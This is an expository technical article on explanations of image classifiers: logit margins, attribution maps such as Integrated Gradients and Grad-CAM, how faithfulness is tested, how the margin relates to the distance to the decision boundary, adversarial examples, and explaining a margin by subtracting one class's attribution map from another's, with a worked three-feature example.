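# Decision-margin explanations of image classifiers and whether they are faithful to the model

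## Class scores, margins and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "airliner". Most explanations of a classifier's output mark the parts of the picture that raised the score of the label it gave. A decision-margin explanation marks the parts that increased the gap between that score and the score of another label. The two kinds of explanation can disagree completely, even for a classifier small enough to work through by hand. Either kind can also look sensible and still be wrong about the classifier, so researchers have put much effort into ways of checking them.

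### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a common format in which each number runs from 0 to 255 and a colour picture has three numbers at every position, for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a convolutional network, the intermediate results keep the layout of the picture. They form a stack of smaller grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs.

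The last layer gives one number per class. This raw score is the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so most classifiers turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes all values positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the classifier's decision.

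What softmax does discard is the overall level of the logits. Add 100 to every one of them and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Only differences between logits matter, and the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends on a single difference:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

The margin is the logit difference z(a) − z(b), where a is the winning class and b is a named competitor. If no competitor is named, b is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. The competitor can also be a set of classes. Grouping all the losing classes gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the winner's probability to the total probability of the other classes.

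The margin is zero when two classes tie for the highest logit. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, and an image's label changes when the image crosses it. The boundary distance is the length of the smallest change that brings an image to the boundary. It depends on both the size of the margin and how steeply the margin falls as the image changes.

Early attempts to explain classifiers could target either a logit or a probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for artificial images that maximise a class's score. They used the logit because a search can raise a class's probability merely by lowering other classes' logits. They also tried the probability, but the resulting images were less striking. The logit was a reasonable choice because they wanted an image of the class itself. But the influence of the other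 classes is a large part of explaining why a network gave one label rather than another.

### A classifier with three features

Suppose, for example, that a classifier with no hidden layers, three input features and three classes receives the input x = (2, 2, 1). The weights are (3, 1, 0) for class A, (3, 0, 1) for class B and (0, 3, 0) for class C. Each class's logit is the sum of its weights times the matching inputs, so A gets 3×2 + 1×2 + 0×1 = 8, B gets 7 and C gets 6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier picks A.

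Because the model does nothing but add up products, each product is that feature's contribution, with little room for dispute.

| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Logit of B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Logit of C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Margin of A over B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Margin of A over C | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Feature 1 supplies six of the eight points in A's logit, so an accurate explanation of that logit must rank it first. But it also adds six points to B's logit, so it has no effect on the margin between A and B. A scores higher than B because of feature 2 and despite feature 3, which favors B in the margin but contributes nothing to A's logit. In the margin between A and C, feature 1 puts A ahead and feature 2 strongly favors C.

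Setting features to zero confirms this. Without feature 2, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7. Without feature 3, A's margin over B grows from 1 to 2. Without feature 1, A still leads B by 1, with logits of 2 and 1, but C wins because its logit stays at 6. The zero in the fourth row therefore shows only that feature 1 does not affect the choice between A and B. A margin explanation covers only the competitor it names, so this one misses feature 1's effect on whether A beats C.

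### Three ways to compute a map

In a deep network the features interact, so a table of products no longer gives their contributions. An attribution method instead assigns each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output f, which may be a logit, a probability or a margin. These numbers form an attribution map, which people usually display as a heat map over the picture. A map for the preference of one class over another is called a contrastive map.

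The input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the oldest of the methods that matter here. It is the rate at which the output changes as pixel i changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues justified it on the grounds that, close to a given image, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are these derivatives. One backward pass computes them all. For display, they dropped the sign and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. This is harmless for locating an object, but dropping the sign would erase the difference between evidence for A and evidence for B.

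In the three-feature example, the gradient of A's logit is (3, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the input recovers the contributions (6, 2, 0). This product is itself an attribution method, called gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that its values add up to the change in output from an all-zero input only when f is linear.

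Gradients fail in a specific way when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, typically a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

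IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function with baseline 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x the full attribution of 1. On a real network, the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method is also linear, so the attribution for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. A margin is one logit minus another, so its attribution is the first logit's attribution minus the second's.

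Neither property determines which baseline to use, and the choice affects the attributions. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero at every black pixel, so a black pixel gets zero attribution however heavily the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they develop different sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

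Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, leaves the pixels alone and works on the last convolutional layer. Write Fₖ(u,v) for the value of feature map k at position (u,v), and N for the number of positions. Then

wₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂f/∂Fₖ(u,v), summed over all positions

map(u,v) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(u,v))

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps, and applies a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The resulting attribution map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, and its values do not add up to the logit. They included the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and because maps without it located objects less well. Those are good reasons if the aim is to locate an object, but an explanation of a margin also needs the regions that favour the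 other class.

Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, path or way of removing a feature, and does not necessarily mean that any method has malfunctioned. They may well be right, but a user with two different maps still doesn't know which one to act on.

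### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for language models and criticized researchers for repeatedly treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

An attribution map can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier has to tell herons from storks, and every heron in its training pictures came from one photographer, who printed a small logo in the bottom left corner. The classifier has learned to rely only on the logo. An explanation method that highlights the largest object near the centre, whatever the network, will produce a map that covers the bird, including its beak and neck. Viewers find this map plausible, but it is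 unfaithful, because painting over the bird leaves the logits unchanged while painting over the logo switches the label to "stork". A map that highlighted only the logo would be faithful, but most viewers would take it for a bug.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that a person who sees an odd map cannot know whether the explanation method or the classifier has failed. A method like the one in the heron story is plausible. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the input gradient, looked much the same afterwards.

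Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject labels supplied by people, since these record what the model ought to rely on, and an explanation has to work for mistaken predictions too. They doubt that any explanation of a complex model is strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Such measures are still hard to obtain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

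### Localisation scores and removal tests

Two families of tests are the most common for images. One is the localisation score, which measures how much of a map falls inside the region people have marked as the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the object. Other versions compute the share of the map inside a box, or the overlap between the brightest pixels and an outline. All of them compare the map with an annotation, so they measure plausibility. They are evidence of faithfulness only if we have separate reason to believe the network relies on the object, and in the heron case the unfaithful map would score perfectly.

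An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows the gap on a real network. They made an adversarial example from a photograph of a dog and a cat, changing the image too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter the network's decision. The network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still accurately located the dog. They count this as robustness, and for locating dogs it is. But the two probabilities imply a margin of about 46 for "airliner" over "boxer", and a map of the boxer logit alone does not show what produced that margin.

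A removal test hides the pixels that a map ranks highest, or restores them to a blank or blurred image, and records how the model's output changes. If the map is right, hiding its top pixels should make the output fall quickly. Removal tests address faithfulness because they use no annotations, but an image with hidden pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and classified removal tests under fidelity, their term for faithfulness. They classified comparisons with a dataset's known answers under both headings, which is justified only when those answers describe what the model uses and not just what is in the picture.

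Selvaraju and colleagues ran both sorts of test. In a modified pointing game, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent, against 60.30 per cent for an earlier contrastive method, c-MWP. To test faithfulness, they masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed, and correlated those changes with the maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three, but it was still weak, and a reader who saw only the pointing game result would expect a much closer match.

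The result of a removal test also depends on which output the tester records. In the three-feature example, removing feature 1 cuts A's logit from 8 to 2, so a test based on the logit favours the map (6, 2, 0). Removing feature 1 does not change A's margin over B, but removing feature 2 cuts that margin from 1 to −1, so a test based on the margin favours the map (0, 2, −1).

### A formal definition

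Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, tried to define faithfulness precisely enough for proofs. They first object to the common shortcut of fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and counting the explanation as faithful if the simple model predicts well. Suppose a credit model penalises an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income may predict the credit model's outputs accurately and still hide the bias.

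Their alternative has a qualitative and a quantitative part. Scores are locally qualitatively faithful if, wherever a feature's score is positive, a slight increase in the feature raises the class's probability and a slight decrease lowers it, and the reverse wherever the score is negative. The restriction to slight changes is necessary. A model that flags values far from zero in either direction becomes less confident as x goes from −0.5 to 0 and more confident as x goes on to 1, so no single sign is right for the whole range. Scores s are locally quantitatively faithful if, for a small change h to the input,

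C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s(x) + e(h)

where C is the class's probability and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself. For a differentiable classifier they prove that the gradient satisfies this condition and that no other set of scores does. They also prove that no qualitatively faithful method can give a feature a sign opposite to the gradient's.

The proof is short because the condition is essentially the textbook definition of a derivative. Whether attribution scores should mean that is open to dispute. At x = 2 on the flat function above, the gradient is zero, which correctly reflects that small changes do nothing, while Integrated Gradients gives 1, which correctly accounts for the output's change from 0 to 1. Potyka and colleagues respond to this objection that averaging can also mislead, since it suggests a steady influence where the effect changes direction.

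Their experiments are inconclusive. They compared each method's scores with the weights of a logistic regression on three tabular datasets. The gradient had a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the weights, which follows from algebra. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs at nearby inputs, had a correlation of at least 0.976. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, had correlations between −0.07 and 0.27. But SHAP estimates contributions, and a feature with a large weight can contribute little if its value is close to average, so a low correlation with the weights is not clear evidence of failure.

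The definition is stated for probabilities, and a class's probability depends on its competitors' logits as well as its own. In the three-feature example, the gradient of A's probability is about (0.18, 0.04, −0.16). Feature 3 has no weight in A's logit but still gets a substantial negative score, because increasing it raises B's logit. In general, the gradient of a class's probability is that probability times a sum of margin gradients, one for each competitor, each weighted by the competitor's probability. The definition can also be applied to quantities other than probabilities. For the margin of A over B alone, it gives (0, 1, −1).

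The paper that presents this result qualifies it for images. It claims the gradient's superiority only for continuous data, and attributes the noisiness of gradients in vision to pixel values being whole numbers. The guarantee is also local, covering only changes small enough for the error term to be negligible, and the change that carries an image across a decision boundary may be larger than that.

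## How the margin relates to distance from the decision boundary

Papers on classifiers use "margin" for both the logit difference and the distance to the decision boundary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn that a larger logit difference need not mean a larger distance. If so, an explanation of why the winning class leads by so much may be of little help in finding which changes to the image would change the prediction.

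### The exact distance for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, the logit of class c is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, w(c)·x + b(c). The margin of a over b is then linear too, with weights w(a) − w(b). Moving the input straight against this vector lowers the margin faster than moving it in any other direction. Each unit of movement lowers the margin by ‖w(a) − w(b)‖, the vector's ordinary length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The two classes therefore tie at a distance of

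d(a, b) = (z(a) − z(b)) / ‖w(a) − w(b)‖

The boundary distance is the smallest of these values over all competitors. For the three-feature classifier with input (2, 2, 1), the formula gives:

| Competitor | Margin of A | Weight difference | Length of difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (0, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | (3, −2, 0) | 3.61 | 0.55 |

B is the runner-up, but the boundary with C is nearer. A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, but it shrinks more than twice as fast when the input moves straight toward the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary with C lowers feature 1 by 0.46 and raises feature 2 by 0.31, at which point A and C tie at 6.92 and B has 5.62. The shortest route to the boundary with B lowers feature 2 by 0.5, raises feature 3 by 0.5 and leaves feature 1 unchanged. So an explanation of the margin over the runner-up involves features 2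 and 3, while an explanation based on the nearest boundary involves features 1 and 2. Both are correct about the classifier, but the first describes A's lead over B and the second describes the smallest change to the input that reaches a boundary.

If we now multiply every weight by ten, the logits become 80, 70 and 60, the margins become 10 and 20, and A's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99995. The lengths of the weight differences also grow tenfold, so the distances are still 0.71 and 0.55, and every input keeps its label. We therefore can't compare a margin of 10 in one network with a margin of 1 in another until we know how steeply each falls as the input moves toward the boundary.

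Distance also depends on how the length of a change is measured. Many studies of images use the largest change to any single value instead of the Euclidean length. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also gives the formula for this distance, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences. The distances in the example become 0.5 to B and 0.4 to C. The order stays the same here, but in general it can change.

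### Estimating the distance for a network

A deep network has no fixed weight difference, but close to a given image the gradient of the margin takes its place. Writing m(x) for the margin, the first-order estimate of the distance is

d ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) uses this ratio to measure how far boundaries shift when engineers store a network's weights with fewer bits. The estimate is exact if the margin falls at a constant rate all the way to the boundary, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, subtracting one half from the earlier function that levels off at x = 1 gives a margin with its boundary at x = 0.5. At x = 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the slope is 1, so the estimate of 0.3 is correct. At x = 2, the margin is 0.5 and the slope is 0, so the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is only 1.5 away.

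DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repairs much of this by repeating the estimate. It works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute the margin over every competitor and the gradient of each margin.
2. Divide each margin by the length of its gradient, and pick the competitor with the smallest ratio.
3. Move to where that competitor would tie if the network were linear.
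4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

DeepFool finishes by lengthening the total change by 2 per cent to make sure that the image has crossed the boundary. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the shortest change. It does give an upper limit on the true distance, which cannot exceed the length of a change that crosses the boundary.

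On two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these upper limits averaged 0.27 and 0.19 per cent of the length of the image. For a picture whose values lie around 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, 0.19 per cent is a change of about a quarter of one step per value. An older method that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient needed changes 13 and 25 times as long on the same networks, so relying on it alone would make the boundaries seem much further away than they are.

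### What adversarial examples show about the distance

Changes of this size produce adversarial examples, and the linear formula partly explains how they can exist, because small changes to many pixels can together outweigh a large margin. Suppose a linear classifier takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the weights for two classes differ by 0.01 for every value. The absolute differences add up to about 1,505. Shifting every value by 0.0066 in the direction that lowers the margin is then enough to erase a margin of 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one. A shift of 0.0066 is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

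High confidence is no evidence that an image is far from the decision boundary. Selvaraju and colleagues made an invisible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the network became almost certain that it showed an airliner. The network gave the original photograph a different label, so a boundary lies between the two images, even closer to the altered one than the original is.

Adversarial examples also show that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. The smallest change that flips a label is faithful in the narrow sense that it would alter the model's decision, but it often looks like faint noise and corresponds to nothing a person would call a reason.

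### Why the exact distance is hard to find

An attack such as DeepFool shows that the boundary is at most so far away. A lower limit needs a statement about every possible change, and the usual tool is a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If this holds for a network's vector of logits, then

boundary distance ≥ margin over the runner-up / (√2 × L)

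The factor √2 arises because a margin involves two logits, which may move in opposite directions. In the three-feature example, L is about 4.41 and the runner-up's margin is 1, so no change shorter than 0.16 can alter the label. This bound is valid but cautious, since the actual distance to the boundary is 0.55. The bound is usually looser in a deep network, because L must be large enough to hold even where the logits change fastest.

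Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, point out that a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that margins rank images by their distance from the decision boundary. The bound limits how large a margin can be at a given distance, but an image far from the boundary may still have a smaller margin than one close to it. They also cite a proof that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

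Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) note in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that finding the exact boundary distance of a ReLU network is also NP-hard. For a given input, each ReLU is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it returns zero), and the network is linear as long as none switches. The possible inputs therefore divide into flat-sided regions, and the nearest tie between classes is easy to find within one region. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and the nearest boundary may lie in any nearby region. Exact methods exist for smaller networks, and Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about 100,000 activations.

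The same geometry shows when the gradient at the image can mislead. The gradient describes only the region that contains the image, and that region may contain no part of the boundary. Wang and colleagues observe that the gradient may then not be perpendicular to any real piece of the boundary, which is one reason to compute maps at a boundary point instead.

### Exact in the last layer, not in the pixels

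The distance formula holds exactly at the last layer of a deep network, which is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers rather than pixels. In this feature space, the distance to the boundary between two classes is again the margin divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the runner-up's boundary is always the nearest, unlike in the three-feature example, and the margin over the runner-up is proportional to the distance to that boundary.

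This exact relationship does not hold in pixel space, because the earlier layers stretch some changes and shrink others, so a small change to the pixels may move the features much further than a larger one. The nearest boundary point in feature space may also be a combination of feature values that no image produces. The margin would rank images correctly by their pixel distance to the boundary only if the earlier layers stretched the space by about the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that some networks come close to this.

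Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the margin ranks images by their distance from the decision boundary. They used 32 networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training data includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. The networks classified small pictures from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). For 10,000 test images per network, the researchers used an attack to estimate each image's pixel distance from the boundary, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. A correlation of 0.85 means that the two rankings put more than nine in ten pairs of images in the same order, while 0.28 means that they do so for fewer than two in three.

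The correlation between distance and margin was at least 0.68 in all but two of the networks. One of the two was trained with the method of Xu and colleagues and the other with a method by Ding and colleagues, both of which aim to increase the boundary distance itself. Two networks are too few to show that such training weakens the correlation. Unequal weight vectors are not the main cause of the two low values, since replacing the margin with the exact feature-space distance only raised them from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. A small extra network, trained to predict pixel distance from the features, raised them to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained information about distance that the margin had lost.

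Suppose an operator treats a low margin as a warning and sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the images whose predicted class an attack could change by altering each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The warning would also flag about 12 per cent of the safe images on the best network and about 83 per cent on the worst. These results cover only adversarially trained networks. In an ordinary network, nearly every image is close to a boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that differences in distance mean much.

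### Many directions that are almost as near

DeepFool returns one direction per image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked how many other directions reach the boundary at almost as short a distance. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label. They then repeatedly searched for the shortest such change at right angles to all those already found, up to 50 directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so many more directions were possible, but each search takes a lot of computation.

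The search found all 50 directions for every image. Their lengths rose slowly, mostly over the first few. The table below gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, a common convolutional design, after changes of various lengths along the first and tenth directions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
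|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about one step out of 255. For the ordinary network, a change of this length in the first direction is nearly always enough to cross the decision boundary. In the tenth direction, it fails for only about one image in nine.

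The network can have fifty short, mutually perpendicular paths to its decision boundary only because that boundary bends. With ten classes, the same search on a linear classifier would find at most nine directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. In the linear three-feature example, the shortest path reaches C at a distance of 0.55, and the shortest path perpendicular to it reaches B at 0.77. The only direction perpendicular to both paths runs parallel to the two boundaries, so it never reaches either.

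Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was much stronger within the set of short directions than in directions chosen at random. The first-order estimate treats the boundary as flat, so it will tend to be wrong in the directions that lead to a nearby boundary.

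Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image, and found that the boundary was mostly close in these directions too. They conclude that images are close to the boundary across large, continuous sets of directions, not just in a few isolated ones. The evidence for the mixtures is weaker than for the 50 original directions, because they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, and for the ordinary network these covered as few as 40 per cent of the sampled directions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions, rather than 50, for over 95 per cent of the images.

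Adversarial training changed the decision boundary far more than the choice of architecture did. It moved the boundary farther from the images, as the table shows, and made it flatter. In the ResNet-50 it also increased the variety of classes across the nearby boundaries for eight of the ten original classes, but these classes were less often related in meaning to the image's own class. The increase in distance is an average over images, but when Xu and colleagues tracked single steps of adversarial training, the boundary moved closer to about 29 per cent of the images that were already easy to attack.

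A single nearest direction correctly identifies the smallest change that would alter the label, but it is an incomplete account of what the decision depends on. The boundary may be only a little closer in that direction than in others, so a slightly better search or a retrained copy of the network might return a different direction. In the three-feature example, reporting only the route to C would leave out feature 3, although the route to B is just 0.16 longer.

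A coarse map of regions may be more stable than the exact pattern of changes, because directions at right angles to each other can still involve the same pixels. For example, brightening two pixels equally is at right angles to brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount, but a map that shows only the size of each change would look the same for both. This stability has to be checked for each network by computing the map for several directions in which the boundary is close and comparing the results.

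### What a label flip implies about the margin

Both the gradient estimate and the Lipschitz bound try to get from the margin to a distance in pixels. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, avoid that step by measuring how far a change to the image moves the logits. Let Δ be the vector of changes in all the logits. They prove that if the label flips, then

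margin over the runner-up ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

The proof takes three steps. For some competitor j to overtake the winner a, the difference Δ(j) − Δ(a) must be at least a's lead over j, which is at least the margin over the runner-up. This difference cannot exceed |Δ(j)| + |Δ(a)|, and that sum is at most √2 times the length of any vector that contains both Δ(j) and Δ(a). The result holds for every classifier and every kind of change, without assuming smoothness. If the logits also have Lipschitz constant L, it gives the lower bound on distance stated above. Kiselev uses a similar result, that if no logit changes by more than η, the predicted class cannot change when the margin is above 2η.

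A modest change Δ in the logits can flip the prediction only if the margin is small, but a small margin does not guarantee a flip. For example, adding 100 to each of three logits gives a Δ of length 173 and leaves the prediction unchanged, however small the margin.

Kalita and Singh turn the inequality into a practical rule. They apply six mild changes to a set of calibration images: a rotation by two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. For each image they record √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖, and they set a threshold that this value should exceed for only 5 per cent of images. A new image from the same source counts as safe if its margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image passes and still flips under one of the six changes is then at most 5 per cent. The highest rate observed in 84 runs was 0.3 per cent. However,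 the rule can leave few images counted as safe. The share ranged from 1.2 per cent for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5 per cent for transformers, a newer type of network, on a dataset with larger images.

Their measurements also show that the size of a pixel change matters much less than its direction. JPEG compression moved the CIFAR-10 images an average distance of 9.3, about half the 19.1 for the brightness change, but it flipped 21.7 per cent of the labels, compared with 2.8 per cent for brightness.

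Kalita and Singh mainly asked whether surviving such changes indicates a prediction's correctness better than its softmax probability does. On clean images, it was a worse indicator. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained, the highest softmax probability scored 0.876, the margin 0.874 and their consistency score 0.819. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation as a single prediction. The inequality suggests that it did worse because a flip depends on the margin and on how far the logits move, and the clean output already contains the margin. Among images with similar margins, the distance moved predicted errors with a score of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

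This supports explaining the margin, at least for ordinary images and mild changes, because the margin largely determines which predictions flip. The support is missing when something has corrupted the logits themselves. On images with added noise, consistency scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin. The most useful single test on these images was blurring, which scored 0.878 compared with the margin's 0.753, presumably because blur removes some of the noise that caused the network's errors. But the benefit almost disappeared when Kalita and Singh fitted the combined score on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise.

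The consistency score and the softmax probability differed most on adversarial examples. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255, the result for telling attacked images from clean ones was 0.83 with the consistency score and 0.37 with the softmax probability. The softmax result was worse than guessing because the attack gives the wrong class a very high probability. An attacker who knew about the test and was allowed 4 steps could lower the consistency score's result to 0.09 by making the altered images unusually stable, but only 6 per cent of those attacks still changed the label.

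## Explaining the margin by subtracting a competitor's attribution map

The simplest way to explain a margin is to compute attribution maps for the winning class and its competitor, then subtract the competitor's map from the winner's. If the attribution method is linear in the output it explains, the result is exactly the attribution map of the margin. The main argument for subtracting is that it removes any amount shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

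### The part of a logit that has no effect

If we add 5 to the weight of feature 2 in all three classes of the three-feature classifier, every logit for the input (2, 2, 1) rises by 10, to 18, 17 and 16. The probabilities stay the same for every input. But feature 2 now contributes 12 points to A's logit instead of 2, and it outranks feature 1, which contributes 6. If we instead subtract 5 from the original weights, feature 2 contributes −8 and seems to count against A. The contributions to the margin of A over B are (0, 2, −1) in all three versions.

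*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes how the heat maps of Grad-CAM and its relatives can change while the probabilities stay the same. Raising the weights that connect one feature map to all the classes by the same amount brightens the heat map wherever that feature is active, and lowering them far enough turns highlighted regions negative. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) makes the same point more generally. Adding the same function g of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, which can be any pattern, but does not change the classifier. The paper concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

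Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a case from VGG19, a standard convolutional network. They changed every logit by adding ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They did not retrain the network or alter the images, and the network's probabilities stayed the same. The Grad-CAM maps computed from the logit for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner, while those computed from the probability did not move. Anyone who can upload to a public model repository could plant a network like this, and its predictions would look normal to users.

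It is less clear how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Lerma and Lucas think such a shift could also arise by accident, and *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not encourage a classifier to relate shared shifts systematically to image features. But there is reason to expect a small shift if the network's last layer is linear. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a derivative of p(c) − 1 for the correct class's logit and p(c) for every other class's. These derivatives sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the classes' weight vectors do too, and the average weight vector stays near its starting value, which is usually close to zero. The average logit then barely depends on the image. The shift argument therefore proves that a classifier's decisions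 do not determine its single-logit maps, without showing that ordinary maps are badly distorted.

Evidence that a few similar classes share is probably a bigger problem in practice. A beak and feathers raise the logits of many bird classes, so they dominate the map of each class's logit without helping to choose between the classes. Feature 1 is shared evidence of this kind for A and B in the example. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that such maps still look sensible because a logit also reflects how typical the image is of its class, so its gradient highlights what the network associates with the class, whether or not this separates the class from others. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 to strengthen this property. Its gradients became more structured and scored better as explanations, but its accuracy fell from 78.01 to 72.20 per cent.

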